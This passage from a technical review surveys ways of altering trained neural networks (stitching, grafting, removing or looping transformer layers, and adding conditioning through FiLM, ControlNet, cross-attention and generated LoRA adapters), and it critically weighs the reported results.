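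Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, went further and stitched together networks that they knew to be different. One was trained to classify plain coloured squares and the other to read grey handwritten digits. They joined the early layers of the colour network to the late layers of the digit network and fitted T on the coloured squares. The stitched network was right 100% of the time. They then replaced the first network with random noise, scattered around one random vector per class. Accuracy was 97% to 100% when they fed the noise into the later blocks of an ImageNet classifier, but below 5% at the first two blocks. They also used the end of a birdsong classifier to sort ten kinds of ImageNet picture, with 88% accuracy.

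Smith and colleagues think that these stitches work because the activations already form a separate cluster for each class. This is mathematically plausible, because T only has to send each cluster to a place that the receiving network assigns to the right class. A linear map can send ten points anywhere if none of them is a linear combination of the others, and a typical layer has far more than ten coordinates. When Smith and colleagues added more scatter to the noise, so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

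Arguably, this is no longer stitching as others use it, since T learns from data that mean nothing to the receiving network. Smith and colleagues chose such data to make sure that no information about digits could leak through. They also ran a conventional version, using digits on coloured backgrounds where either the colour or the shape identifies the class. A network that classified by colour stitched well into one that classified by shape.

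A failed stitch is harder to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity still accept failure under task-loss matching as evidence that two networks differ. Smith and colleagues reply that training may have failed to find a good map, and Csiszárik and colleagues' experience with starting points suggests that this happens.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, aim to make stitching a sound measure of similarity. They attribute the false matches to what network A ignores. For each training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until A's early layers respond to it almost exactly as they do to the picture. They then fit T on these altered inputs, using B's responses to them as the target. If B ignores the same things as A, it also responds to the altered inputs as it does to the original pictures, so T learns a map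 that works on real pictures. If B relies on something that A ignores, it responds differently to the altered inputs, and the stitch fails on real pictures.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with a network that had learned to classify pictures by a single coloured pixel, which they had added to reveal the class. Under ordinary stitching, its deep layers appeared highly similar to those of a network that had learned from normal pictures. With the altered inputs, agreement soon fell to the level of chance, while two normally trained networks still matched fairly well. Direct matching, which had also given misleadingly high similarity under the ordinary procedure, showed the same pattern with the altered inputs. The remedy does not work if T learns from the labels alone, because then B's own responses play no part. The researchers tested only image classifiers, and they concede that nobody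 has a true measure of similarity to check theirs against.

Ordinary stitching is therefore poor evidence that two networks work alike, and the Anna Karenina scenario needs better support. If someone only wants a working network, it hardly matters whether T translates or hacks, as long as the inputs stay similar to those used to fit T.

### Stitching as an engineering tool

One practical use is to make models of intermediate size. A company may have a small model and a large one but want something in between for a particular device. It can connect the small model's early layers to the large model's late layers instead of training a new model from scratch, though there may be hundreds of places to join them.

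Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, choose where to stitch the two models together by attaching a simple classifier to every block of both and comparing the classifiers' class probabilities. They look for a pair of blocks with similar probabilities, followed in the large model by a block that changes its input a lot, on the theory that such a block can absorb the remaining mismatch. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning, their stitched image classifiers were up to 1.21% more accurate than those of an earlier method, SN-Net, for the same amount of computation, or equally accurate with 1.33 times less computation.

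They also stitched together two Llama 3.2 language models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A 1.4-billion-parameter hybrid made with their method scored 0.593 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers, while a 1.6-billion-parameter hybrid joined by layer count scored 0.576. This result favours their way of choosing where to join the models, but it does not show whether the hybrid is better than the original small model.

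Stitching can also combine models whose owners cannot share their data. In *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025) used 185 MRI scans from one Dutch hospital and 68 from another. Each hospital had its own network for outlining organs near the tumour. Averaging the two networks' final outputs gave a model that generalised better but did worse on each hospital's own patients. Guijt and colleagues therefore also joined the networks in the middle. One stitching layer translates the first network's activations for the second, and another does the reverse. Each network then continues with the average of its own activations and the translated ones. With a well-placed pair of stitches, the combined model recovered most of the lost performance on local patients and still generalised better. Fitting the stitches took under an hour and needed data from only one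 hospital, but both networks have to run for every scan.

They also improved direct matching by measuring the mismatch further along in the network, after differences that have no effect have disappeared. If a ReLU comes next, for example, mistaking −1 for −5 makes no difference because both become 0, but mistaking 1 for 5 may matter a great deal.

### Replacing operators inside one network

The replacement can also be a new part rather than one taken from another trained network. In *Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting*, Chandrasegaran, Poli and colleagues (2025) replace the attention or MLP parts of a trained model with new parts of a different kind. This lets them test whether a design works without having to train it from scratch. Most of their experiments use DiT-XL/2, a 28-layer transformer that generates images by removing noise step by step.

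Grafting has two stages. The first trains each new part separately to reproduce the outputs of the part it replaces, and 8,000 images can be enough for this. This is direct matching again, except that it fits the whole replacement instead of a map. The second stage fine-tunes the entire network on a limited amount of data, because each new part introduces small errors that carry over to the next.

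The choice of error measure matters in the first stage because some activations are extremely large, and the usual squared error gives these outliers a lot of influence. Absolute error worked better for attention, but squared error worked better for the MLPs, which have twice as many weights.

To find out how much damage the procedure itself does, Chandrasegaran and colleagues replaced parts with identical ones that had random weights, which they call self-grafting. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and for which lower is better. These are the results for replacing all 28 attention parts:

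| Training of the new parts | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 289.23 |
| First stage only | 16.78 |
| Both stages, fine-tuning on 0.63% of the data | 11.26 |
| Both stages, fine-tuning on 5% | 2.70 |
| Both stages, fine-tuning on 10% | 2.49 |
| Original model | 2.27 |

Replacing all the MLPs in the same way gave 2.54. Next came new designs, which used convolutions, attention limited to nearby positions, or other cheaper parts in some of the layers. Several of these hybrids scored between 2.38 and 2.64, each for less than 2% of the computation that the original training took. Since even identical parts do not quite get back to 2.27, much of the remaining gap may come from the grafting and not from the designs. (The comparison is rough, because self-grafting replaced every part of a kind and these hybrids only some.)

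They also grafted PixArt-Σ, which generates large images from text, and made it 1.43 times faster. Its score for following the text prompt fell from 49.75 to 47.78. This is a drop of about 2 points, or 4% of the original score, though they describe it as less than 2%. In another experiment, they rewired DiT-XL/2 to run pairs of successive layers in parallel, which halved its depth to 14 and gave an FID of 2.77.

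Nvidia's Puzzle, a method from 2024, applies a similar idea to language models and automates the choice of parts. For every layer it prepares a set of cheaper variants, such as attention with fewer keys and values, a narrower MLP, or nothing at all, and trains each variant to imitate the original part. It then puts the variants into the original model one at a time and scores how much each one changes the output. Choosing the best combination becomes an optimisation problem:

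```
choose one variant v for each layer l
to minimise   the sum of damage(l, v)
so that       total memory and running time stay within budget
```

Standard software can solve this even when the number of combinations is astronomically large. However, the method assumes that the damage from separate changes adds up, and two changes that are harmless alone may do harm together. A final round of training the new model to imitate the original repairs some of that harm. Nvidia used Puzzle to turn the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 into a 51-billion-parameter model that runs about twice as fast with little loss of accuracy.

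### How much training does an exchange need?

Parts of one network can sometimes replace parts of another without further training. In 2024 Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one on mathematics in English and the other on general instructions in another language, such as Swahili or Bengali. They then replaced the first and last few layers of the mathematics copy with those of the language copy. Without retraining, the combined model did about 10% better than either copy on mathematics problems in the second language. They chose those layers because fine-tuning on a language had changed the outer layers most, while the middle layers mattered more for mathematics.

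This works because the two networks have a common origin, so the residual stream still represents information in much the same way in each. Averaging the weights of fine-tuned copies also depends on a common origin, as does the Goliath merge, which alternates blocks of layers from two fine-tuned models. Lenc and Vedaldi's networks had no common origin, so the error was over 99% when the map was left out.

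A fitted linear map is often enough to connect parts of separately trained networks if there is only one connection, the two connected layers are at similar depths and the networks have learned similar tasks. The map becomes less reliable closer to the output, as it did with the Places network, and fitting it by task loss risks hacking.

Retraining is needed when many parts are replaced or when a new part cannot do what the old one did. Chandrasegaran and colleagues replaced five attention parts of DiT-XL/2 without fine-tuning and got an FID of 2.51. Replacing all 28 with only the same first stage gave a much worse FID of 16.78. Limiting all of the model's attention to nearby positions, with no training, gave 53.9, even though more than half of its layers already put most of their attention there.

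## What happens when layers are removed, repeated or reordered?

Researchers can also keep a model's own parts and change only which layers run, how often and in what order. Transformers tolerate this surprisingly well. A model often still works after someone deletes a middle layer or swaps two neighbouring layers, even without further training or a stitching layer.

The main reason is the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Deleting a layer removes one term from the sum and alters the later terms, because every later layer receives a different input. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, point out that both effects should be small if the layer changes the stream only slightly. They also expected deleting an early layer to do more harm, because more layers come after it.

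In this example, a stream holds a single number, 10, and passes through two layers. Layer P adds 1, and layer Q adds a tenth of whatever it receives. The last column shows the outcome in a plain chain, where each layer passes on only its own result instead of adding it to the stream.

| Layers run | With the running sum | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 12.1 | 0.1 |
| Q, P | 12 | 1 |
| Q only | 11 | 1 |
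| P, Q, Q | 13.31 | 0.01 |

Every change moves the result by 10% or less when the running sum is kept, but the same changes each make the result ten times too large or too small when it is removed.

### Earlier work on deletion and reordering

In 2016 Veit and colleagues found that image networks with a running sum tolerate the loss of a layer, while similar networks without a running sum do not. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on a transformer in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity.

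Gromov and colleagues deleted blocks of consecutive layers. For a given block size, they removed the block whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as its input, then repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the Llama-2 models stayed close to their original scores until 45% to 55% of the layers were gone, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. Qwen models dropped at about 20%. The most expendable blocks were usually deep in the network, though they never included the final layer. Simply deleting the deepest layers except the last worked almost as well after fine-tuning, but badly without it.

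Removing layers affected MMLU scores less than scores on some other tests. Llama-2 70B got worse at GSM8K (school maths word problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) as soon as any layers were missing. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers store much of the knowledge and the deeper ones matter more for reasoning.

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) tried other arrangements of the middle layers, mostly in Llama2-7B. Running them in random order did the least damage, followed by reversing them, running them all in parallel and averaging the results, and skipping them. Replacing them all with copies of the central layer did by far the most damage. The middle layers can evidently use each other's output, but they do different things with it. Changing their order reduced performance most on maths problems.

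Models also differ in how well they tolerate these changes. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy after losing a layer or having two neighbouring layers swapped, and that models with more layers were more robust. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares the effective depth of eight models, a measure of how the residual stream's state builds up through the network. Models with less effective depth for their number of layers could lose more layers, but the relationship was weaker when measured by the share of layers lost, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

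### Running a block twice

Hobbyists were already building models with layers out of order in 2023. One was Goliath-120b, the merge mentioned earlier of two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B. The blocks taken from the two models overlapped, so at the joints a later layer of one model passed its output to an earlier layer of the other, which had never received such input in training. Goliath still worked, which suggested to David Noel Ng, who blogs as dnhkng, that a single model might benefit from running some of its own layers twice. Ng described his experiment with this idea in one blog post and tested a newer model in a second, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026).

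Ng labels each version of a model with two numbers, (i, j). The stream passes through layers 0 to j − 1, goes back to layer i, and continues to the end, so that layers i to j − 1 run twice. In a model with nine layers, numbered 0 to 8, the version (2, 7) runs them in this order:

```
0 1 2 3 4 5 6 → 2 3 4 5 6 → 7 8
```

This takes 14 steps instead of nine and needs no new weights. Qwen2-72B has 80 layers, so there are 3,240 possible blocks (80 × 81 / 2), or 3,241 versions including the original. Ng tested them on a pair of consumer graphics cards, using two tasks with very short answers. One was hard arithmetic, such as finding the cube root of a large number, which the model had to do without writing out any working. Close guesses earned partial credit. The other, from EQ-Bench, was to judge how strongly a character in a short scene would feel various emotions. The best version overall was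 (45, 52), which runs the seven layers from 45 to 51 twice.

In 2024 Ng applied this repetition to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B, and the result took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Test | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 | −2.05% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 | +2.51% |
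| MATH, hardest level | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 | +8.16% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 | +2.58% |
| MuSR (long reasoning puzzles) | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 | +17.72% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 | +0.31% |
| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 | +2.61% |

Ng reports the gains as relative percentages, which look much larger than the changes in points. Still, Ng had not used any of these tests to choose the block, so the improvement did not simply come from picking the version with the best leaderboard score. It is less clear how much of the improvement is luck, because just over half of the net gain comes from MuSR, which has only about 750 questions.

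For the second post, Ng ran larger searches on Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model, including versions that repeated several separate blocks. Ng then retested 397 of the best candidates on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotional scenes. Four versions offered the best trade-off between score and extra computation, and each repeats a single block. The gains here are in points out of 100:

| Layers run twice | Extra layers to run | Arithmetic | Emotions |
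|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6% | +1.8 | +9.5 |
| 31 to 33 | 4.7% | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| 30 to 34 | 7.8% | +2.8 | +9.8 |
| 26 to 33 | 12.5% | +2.8 | +10.1 |

These figures are probably a little too high, because Ng chose the four winners by their scores on these same questions. They also fit poorly with Ng's original theory that the middle layers form circuits that are useful only when run whole, because repeating layer 33 alone gives most of the benefit.

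### Smaller gains in controlled studies

Other researchers have mostly found that plain repetition does harm. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) took each block of Gemma 2 2B in turn and ran it three times. Every resulting version did worse than the original on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The researchers suspect that repetition produces activations unlike those the layers received in training. To correct this, they average the stream after each loop with its earlier states, including the one from a normal pass.

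Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, arrive at a similar remedy from numerical analysis. They treat a block as one large step towards a point that the later layers expect. Running the block again overshoots that point, so they take K smaller steps instead. With g(x) for the block's normal output, each step is:

```
x ← (1 − 1/K)·x + (1/K)·g(x)
```

With K = 2, layer Q above turns an input of 10 into 10.5 after the first step and 11.025 after the second. A single normal pass gives 11, and plain repetition gives 12.1. The paper's final recipe mixes the result with the block's normal output, which brings it even closer to that output.

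These versions do better than plain repetition, but the gains are small. Averaging raised Gemma 2 2B from 68.75% to 69.53% on WinoGrande and from 25.02% to 26.00% on GSM8K, with margins of error of about 1.3 and 1.2 points. Llama 3 8B improved on some tests and got worse on others. Adding random noise of the same size did not produce the same gains, so the loops may well do something useful. Still, most of the individual improvements are too small to distinguish from chance. Chen and colleagues' largest headline gain was 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro, for Qwen3-4B. Results depend heavily on how many layers are looped. In a 28-layer Qwen3 model, looping four middle layers raised the average over 16 tasks by 0.55 points, looping six lowered it by 0.82, and looping all the layers lowered it by 27.73.

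None of this rules out Ng's result, because Ng used a much larger model, repeated the block once instead of twice, and chose it from thousands of candidates. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) also saw an improvement from plain repetition when they ran layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B twice on part of MMLU-Pro.

But repeating a block adds computation for every token, and that computation could be used in other ways, such as running a larger model. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added a loop to Qwen3-8B without further training, which raised the number of layers run from 36 to 45. The model's score rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but neither change was statistically significant. The larger Qwen3-14B, without a loop, scored 80.2%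 on MATH-500 and took about 1.3 times as long as the looped model.

### A search that knows the answer

The experiments so far use the same order of layers for every question. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) look for a separate order for each question, which they call a program of layers. Their search skips or repeats some layers, checks whether the model's answer is correct, and concentrates on the kinds of changes that have worked. On the easiest of five sets of maths problems, Llama 3.2 3B got 37.7% right with the standard order. For 85.0% of the problems, the search found at least one order that gave the right answer.

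Nobody could get 85% in practice, because the search recognises a good order by checking the model's answer against the right one. Some of its successes must also be luck. Suppose each order has a 5% chance of producing the right answer by accident, independently of the others. After 50 orders, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. The fair comparison is therefore with repeated sampling, in which the unmodified model answers the same question several times with some randomness and one correct answer counts as success.

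Li and colleagues make this comparison for a more practical method. They train a small network, with about 2.1 million weights, to predict good orders from the question alone. It produces a ranked list, so one can use its first choice or try several. These are their results for Llama 3.2 3B, in per cent:

| Problems | Standard order | Predictor's first choice | Any of five samples | Any of predictor's five orders |
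|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 51.1 | 54.6 | 65.2 | 74.5 |
| Hardest | 26.1 | 26.9 | 34.5 | 41.9 |

The standard score on the easiest problems is higher here than in the search experiment, so the 85% can't be compared with these figures. Five orders scored 9.3 and 7.4 points higher than five samples. The first choice, the only one that matters to someone who needs a single answer, gained 3.5 points on the easiest problems and 0.8 on the hardest.

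Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the study on six models with their own version of the search. They confirmed that it finds successful orders for many questions, that repeating layers helps more than skipping them, and that combining the two works best. They also tested a single fixed order for all problems of the same difficulty, chosen on separate questions. Some of their results, again in per cent:

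| Model and problems | Standard order | Fixed order | Any of five samples | Any of predictor's five orders | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, easiest | 18.8 | 17.2 | 27.2 | 26.5 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, easiest | 48.2 | 48.2 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, hardest | 9.4 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 17.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, easiest | 63.2 | 64.9 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 97.1 |

The predictor's first choice has no column because it was always the standard order. The search column has no fair comparison, because the search makes many more than five attempts per question and both papers' tables stop at five samples. Changing the order does help when the number of attempts is equal. The five most successful orders, the same for every question in a set, solved 43% of the problems on average, compared with 37% for five samples. But this still requires a way to tell which of the five answers is right.

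When Westerhoff and colleagues replicated Li and colleagues' original setup, the predictor helped only where the prompt had led the model to answer in the wrong format. One fixed layer order corrected this better than the predictor did. Both studies cut the model off after 50 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a problem. Qwen3-32B gained from a fixed order because it then answered before the cut-off. Westerhoff and colleagues could neither explain nor reproduce the accuracy that Li and colleagues report for Llama 3.2 3B, which had no format problem.

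They found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. When they shuffled the answer options in MMLU-Pro, the layer orders that had corrected Qwen3-8B's mistakes did worse than the standard order. Those layer orders had mostly favoured the letter of the right answer, regardless of the text beside it. The maths corrections were also fragile. When a layer order contained several changes, undoing one brought back a wrong answer in 45% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

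### Stages or gradual refinement?

Ng thinks a model works in three phases. The first layers turn the text into a language-independent internal form, the middle layers reason in that form, and the last layers turn the result back into words. To test this, Ng gave Qwen3.5-27B a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. Averaged over the layers, the activations for a text and its translation had a cosine similarity of 0.920, compared with 0.882 for different texts in the same language. Four texts are a very small sample, but other evidence also suggests that the first and last layers differ from the middle ones. In Qwen3-8B, Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when they skipped or repeated a block that included layers on both sides of layer 6.

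On the other view, depth is mainly a series of small improvements to the same prediction, spread over similar layers. Lys and colleagues favour this view, which explains why deleting a layer often does little harm and why a few extra steps can help if they stay close to the normal path. But if the layers were nearly interchangeable, copies of the central layer should have worked well in place of its neighbours, and in Sun and colleagues' experiment they were the worst substitute.

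The two views are compatible. The first and last layers can have special roles while the middle ones make small but different changes to a shared representation. Lad and colleagues propose four stages, one of which is gradual refinement. Much less evidence supports the idea that a particular block, such as layers 45 to 51 of Qwen2-72B, is a reasoning circuit. Running that block twice raised some scores, but the improvement doesn't show what its layers do.

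### Training models to use repeated layers

Repeating layers is more reliable if training continues afterwards. In depth up-scaling, developers copy some of the layers and then train the enlarged model, so the copies can diverge from the originals. SOLAR 10.7B began as two copies of a 32-layer model. Its developers removed the last eight layers from one copy and the first eight from the other, then stacked the rest into a 48-layer model. The telecoms company KT used depth up-scaling to expand a model from 8 billion to 11.5 billion parameters (*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models*, 2026). Unlike running the same layers in a loop, depth up-scaling increases the storage a model needs.

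Growing a model during training also seems to prepare it to run layers in a loop. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that such models improve consistently when their middle blocks run more than once. Other projects train models specifically to loop, which takes considerable compute. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, was trained on 800 billion tokens. Converting an existing 1-billion-parameter model into a looped one took about 50 billion tokens.

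A converted model may perform worse without the loop, because both modes use the same weights. Shen, Zhao and Li (2026) measured this in *One Model, Two Paths*, using an eight-layer model whose middle four layers could run once (the normal mode) or twice (the looped mode). Compared with ordinary further training, training only the looped mode lowered that mode's prediction error by 0.009 but raised the normal mode's by 0.171. When the normal mode counted for 5% of the training objective, its error rose by only 0.036, and the looped mode's error was still 0.006 lower.

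Sukthanker and Cameron tested whether training with less computation is enough. They fine-tuned models with a loop on 100 million tokens and compared each with an unlooped model trained the same way. The loop raised the average score on GSM8K and MATH-500 from 44.2% to 48.3% for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, but made no significant difference at 4 and 9 billion. The small model lost some points because it often ran out of tokens before finishing. Making it stop and answer shortly before the limit raised the unlooped score to 54% without extra computation. When both versions followed this rule and used the same amount of computation, the looped model still scored higher, at 57.3% compared with 54.8%.

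Even so, the 4-billion-parameter model without a loop scored 83% and was only 1.4 times slower per token than the small model with a loop. But it needs about five times as much memory, so a loop makes most sense on a device that has no room for a larger model.

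## How can a trained network be made to respond to a new signal?

An image generator that takes only text can't accept a sketch, and a language model trained only on text can't accept a picture. Conditioning makes a sub-module's computation depend on such an additional signal. The signal can change the activations inside the sub-module or the weights that produce them. Usually the original weights stay frozen, and training updates only the new parts that convert the signal into these changes.

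### Scaling and shifting features

The simplest kind of conditioning multiplies each feature by one number and adds another. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, compute both numbers from the signal. The name stands for feature-wise linear modulation. For a feature F and a signal s:

```
FiLM(F) = γ(s)·F + β(s)
```

Each feature has its own γ and β. In the original two-unit network, let s be a single number that scales the hidden values by 1 − s and 1 + s, then shifts them by 0 and s:

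| Signal | Hidden values for (2, 1) | Output | Hidden values for (1, 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | (1, 3) | 5 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| s = 1 | (0, 7) | 7 | (0, 7) | 7 |

When s = 0, the network behaves as before. When s = 1, the first unit is off and the network can no longer distinguish the two inputs.

Perez and colleagues used FiLM to answer questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects, such as how many green things are the same size as a certain block. One network read the question and produced a scale and a shift for each of 128 features in each of four blocks of an image network. The question therefore reached the image network as only 1,024 numbers. The system answered 97.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people.

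The scales carried most of the information. When Perez and colleagues replaced every shift in the trained system with its average, accuracy fell by 1.0 point, but doing the same to the scales lowered it by 65.4 points. However, a system they trained with shifts alone was only 1.5 points less accurate. The first experiment therefore shows what that particular network relied on, and another network could have performed the task differently.

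FiLM's blocks were trained from scratch together with the question network, so FiLM began as a way to design networks, not to modify trained ones. Newer designs such as DiT, the image generator in the grafting experiments, still use it to scale and shift features according to the image's class and the amount of noise left.

### Branches that start at zero

Adding a new part with random weights to a finished network disturbs everything after it. ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) introduced in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, avoids this. It lets the image generator Stable Diffusion follow a sketch, an outline, a depth map or a human pose. For a block F of the generator, with input x and an encoded sketch c, the new output is:

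```
y = F(x) + Z2( F′( x + Z1(c) ) )
```

F stays frozen, and F′ is a trainable copy of it. Z1 and Z2 are "zero convolutions", small layers whose weights and biases start at zero. At the first training step, Z1 turns the sketch into zero, so the copy receives only x and computes the same result as the original. Z2 then turns that result into zero, which leaves y = F(x).

It may seem that a branch multiplied by zero could never learn. To see why it can, let F(x) = 3x, x = 2 and c = 1, and let Z1 and Z2 multiply by single weights w1 and w2:

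```
y = 6 + w2 · 3·(2 + w1·1)
```

When both weights are zero, y is 6. Raising w2 by a small amount raises y by 6 times that amount, so training can change w2. The gradient for w1 is 3·w2, which is zero, so w1 doesn't change in the first update. Suppose that update sets w2 to 0.1. The output is now 6.6 for any sketch, because w1 is still zero. But w1 now has a gradient of 0.3, so the next update can change it, and the sketch can then affect the output. This works only because the copy also receives x. If it received only w1·c, both gradients would be zero and neither weight would ever change.

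ControlNet copies the first 13 of Stable Diffusion's 25 blocks and adds the copies' outputs to the connections that lead into the last 12. From the start of training, the pictures look good but don't match the input sketch. Then, usually within 10,000 steps, the model abruptly begins to follow it.

Zhang, Rao and Agrawala also tried random starting weights in place of the zeros. The results dropped to about the level of a stripped-down version that used a single new layer in place of each copied block and failed when the text prompt was vague or missing. They conclude that the early noise had destroyed what the copy inherited. That comparison rests on sample pictures. When 12 people ranked results for 20 sketches, the full version averaged 4.22 out of 5 for quality and the stripped-down one 3.93, so the copy's advantage was fairly small in that test.

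The method also needs little data and compute. Zhang and colleagues trained a depth-map ControlNet on 200,000 pictures in five days, using one consumer graphics card. People could not reliably tell its pictures from those of an industrial model trained on over 12 million pictures for thousands of GPU hours. ControlNet is still in use. *Text2Thermal* (2026), which generates thermal images, attaches one to a frozen generator in essentially the original form.

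### Gated cross-attention

DeepMind's Flamingo models, from 2022, apply the same principle to language models that take in pictures. In ordinary attention the queries, keys and values all come from the text. Cross-attention takes the queries from the text and the keys and values from another source, here an image encoder. Flamingo puts new cross-attention layers between the frozen layers of a language model, and each has a gate, a single trainable number α:

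```
h′ = h + tanh(α)·CrossAttention(h, s)
```

(A gated MLP follows and works the same way.) Tanh keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1. Since tanh(0) = 0, starting α at zero leaves the residual stream h unchanged. At α = 0.5, 46% of the new layer's output enters the stream. Unlike ControlNet's copies, the new layers start from random weights, but training again changes the gate first, then the weights behind it.

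The size of the gated output is a better guide to how much a layer uses the picture than the value of its trained gate. Like any single weight, the gate can be rescaled along with its neighbours without changing the network's function.

Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models, from 2024, also add cross-attention layers to a frozen language model. Many other models instead convert the picture into extra tokens and run them through the ordinary layers along with the text.

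### From trained adapters to generated ones

LoRA, described earlier, follows the same rule for weights. Its update BA is zero at first because B starts at zero, but B has a gradient because A starts with random values. After training, the update, usually called an adapter, is fixed. One can swap adapters, but each new task or document requires another training run. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, can produce the adapter directly.

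Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, do this for documents. Their hypernetwork, built at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, has 309 million weights and writes adapters for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google:

1. Gemma reads the document, and the software saves the activations at every layer.
2. For each layer, eight learned queries collect information from those activations by cross-attention, which gives eight vectors whatever the document's length.
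3. Each vector becomes one row of A and one column of B, so the adapter has rank 8. It changes the matrix through which the layer's MLP writes to the residual stream.
4. Gemma answers questions with the adapter loaded and no document in the prompt.

The hypernetwork processes long documents in pieces. Stacking the pieces' matrices gives an adapter of higher rank, which is equivalent to adding their separate updates. To train the hypernetwork, Charakorn and colleagues minimise the difference between the probabilities Gemma assigns to each answer with the document in its prompt and those it assigns with only the adapter. They use the term "context distillation" for the slow version of this, which trains a separate adapter for every document by gradient descent.

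On SQuAD, a reading test with short passages, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it gets with the passage in its prompt. Results for longer documents varied more. These are again percentages of the score with the document (shortened if necessary) in the prompt:

| Test | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation, 25 generated questions | Distillation on the test question itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 85.7 | 74.5 | 90.1 |
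| MultiFieldQA | 48.1 | 52.8 | 104.1 |
| QASPER | 53.4 | 48.0 | 94.5 |

The last column is an upper limit, because nobody knows the question in advance. Doc-to-LoRA took about 0.2 seconds per document, while distillation with generated questions took around seven minutes. Doc-to-LoRA's speed is more impressive than its accuracy, which on two of the tests was only about half of what the prompt gives.

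In another test, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in filler text. It did so almost perfectly in texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times Gemma's normal limit, although the training texts had at most 256 tokens. But the question was the same throughout training and testing, so the hypernetwork could learn exactly what to store.

The adapters can also make a model perform worse. When Charakorn and colleagues made one from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked the model SQuAD questions without the passages, its score fell from 0.201 to 0.096. The hypernetwork had been trained only on questions about the document it was given, and they suspect this caused the drop. The hypernetwork also works for only one target model, and training it took five days on eight high-end GPUs.

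Later work tries to remove some of these limits. *Internalizer* (2026) shares most of the hypernetwork between target models and refits only thin layers at each end. Its largest target has 284 billion parameters. With the adapter, that model correctly predicts 84.9% of the tokens in an unseen document when given the true preceding tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without it. This measures recitation, and *Internalizer* has not yet tested the adapters on real tasks. *Latent Merger* (2026) combines the adapters for several documents into a single adapter of limited rank, and *vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters to update an agent's weights after spoken-style feedback from a supervisor.

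### Compiling a description into an adapter

The signal can also be a description of a task. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) aims to replace repeated calls to a large model with a small file that runs on a laptop. A programmer describes a function that is hard to write as code, such as deciding whether an email is urgent. A 4-billion-parameter model rewrites the description clearly and adds examples. A second model of the same size, the compiler, then produces a LoRA adapter for a frozen 0.6-billion-parameter model, the interpreter. The interpreter reads the rewritten description along with each input.

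The compiler produces the adapter's roughly 40 million numbers by combining a shared set of learned matrices. It averages its own activations into a single vector and uses that to compute about 25,000 mixing coefficients for the matrices. More flexible designs did worse, and the researchers can't explain why. Each adapter takes up 23 MB when compressed.

They trained the compiler on 10 million examples written by GPT-5.2, and tested it on new descriptions from the same source and on 1,618 that visitors had entered in a public demo. The figures are percentages of answers that match the reference exactly:

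| Model | Generated tasks | Visitors' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, prompted | 9.8 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned once for all tasks | 58.4 | not tested |
| Qwen3 0.6B with a compiled adapter | 73.8 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 68.7 | 51.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B, prompted | 85.5 | not tested |

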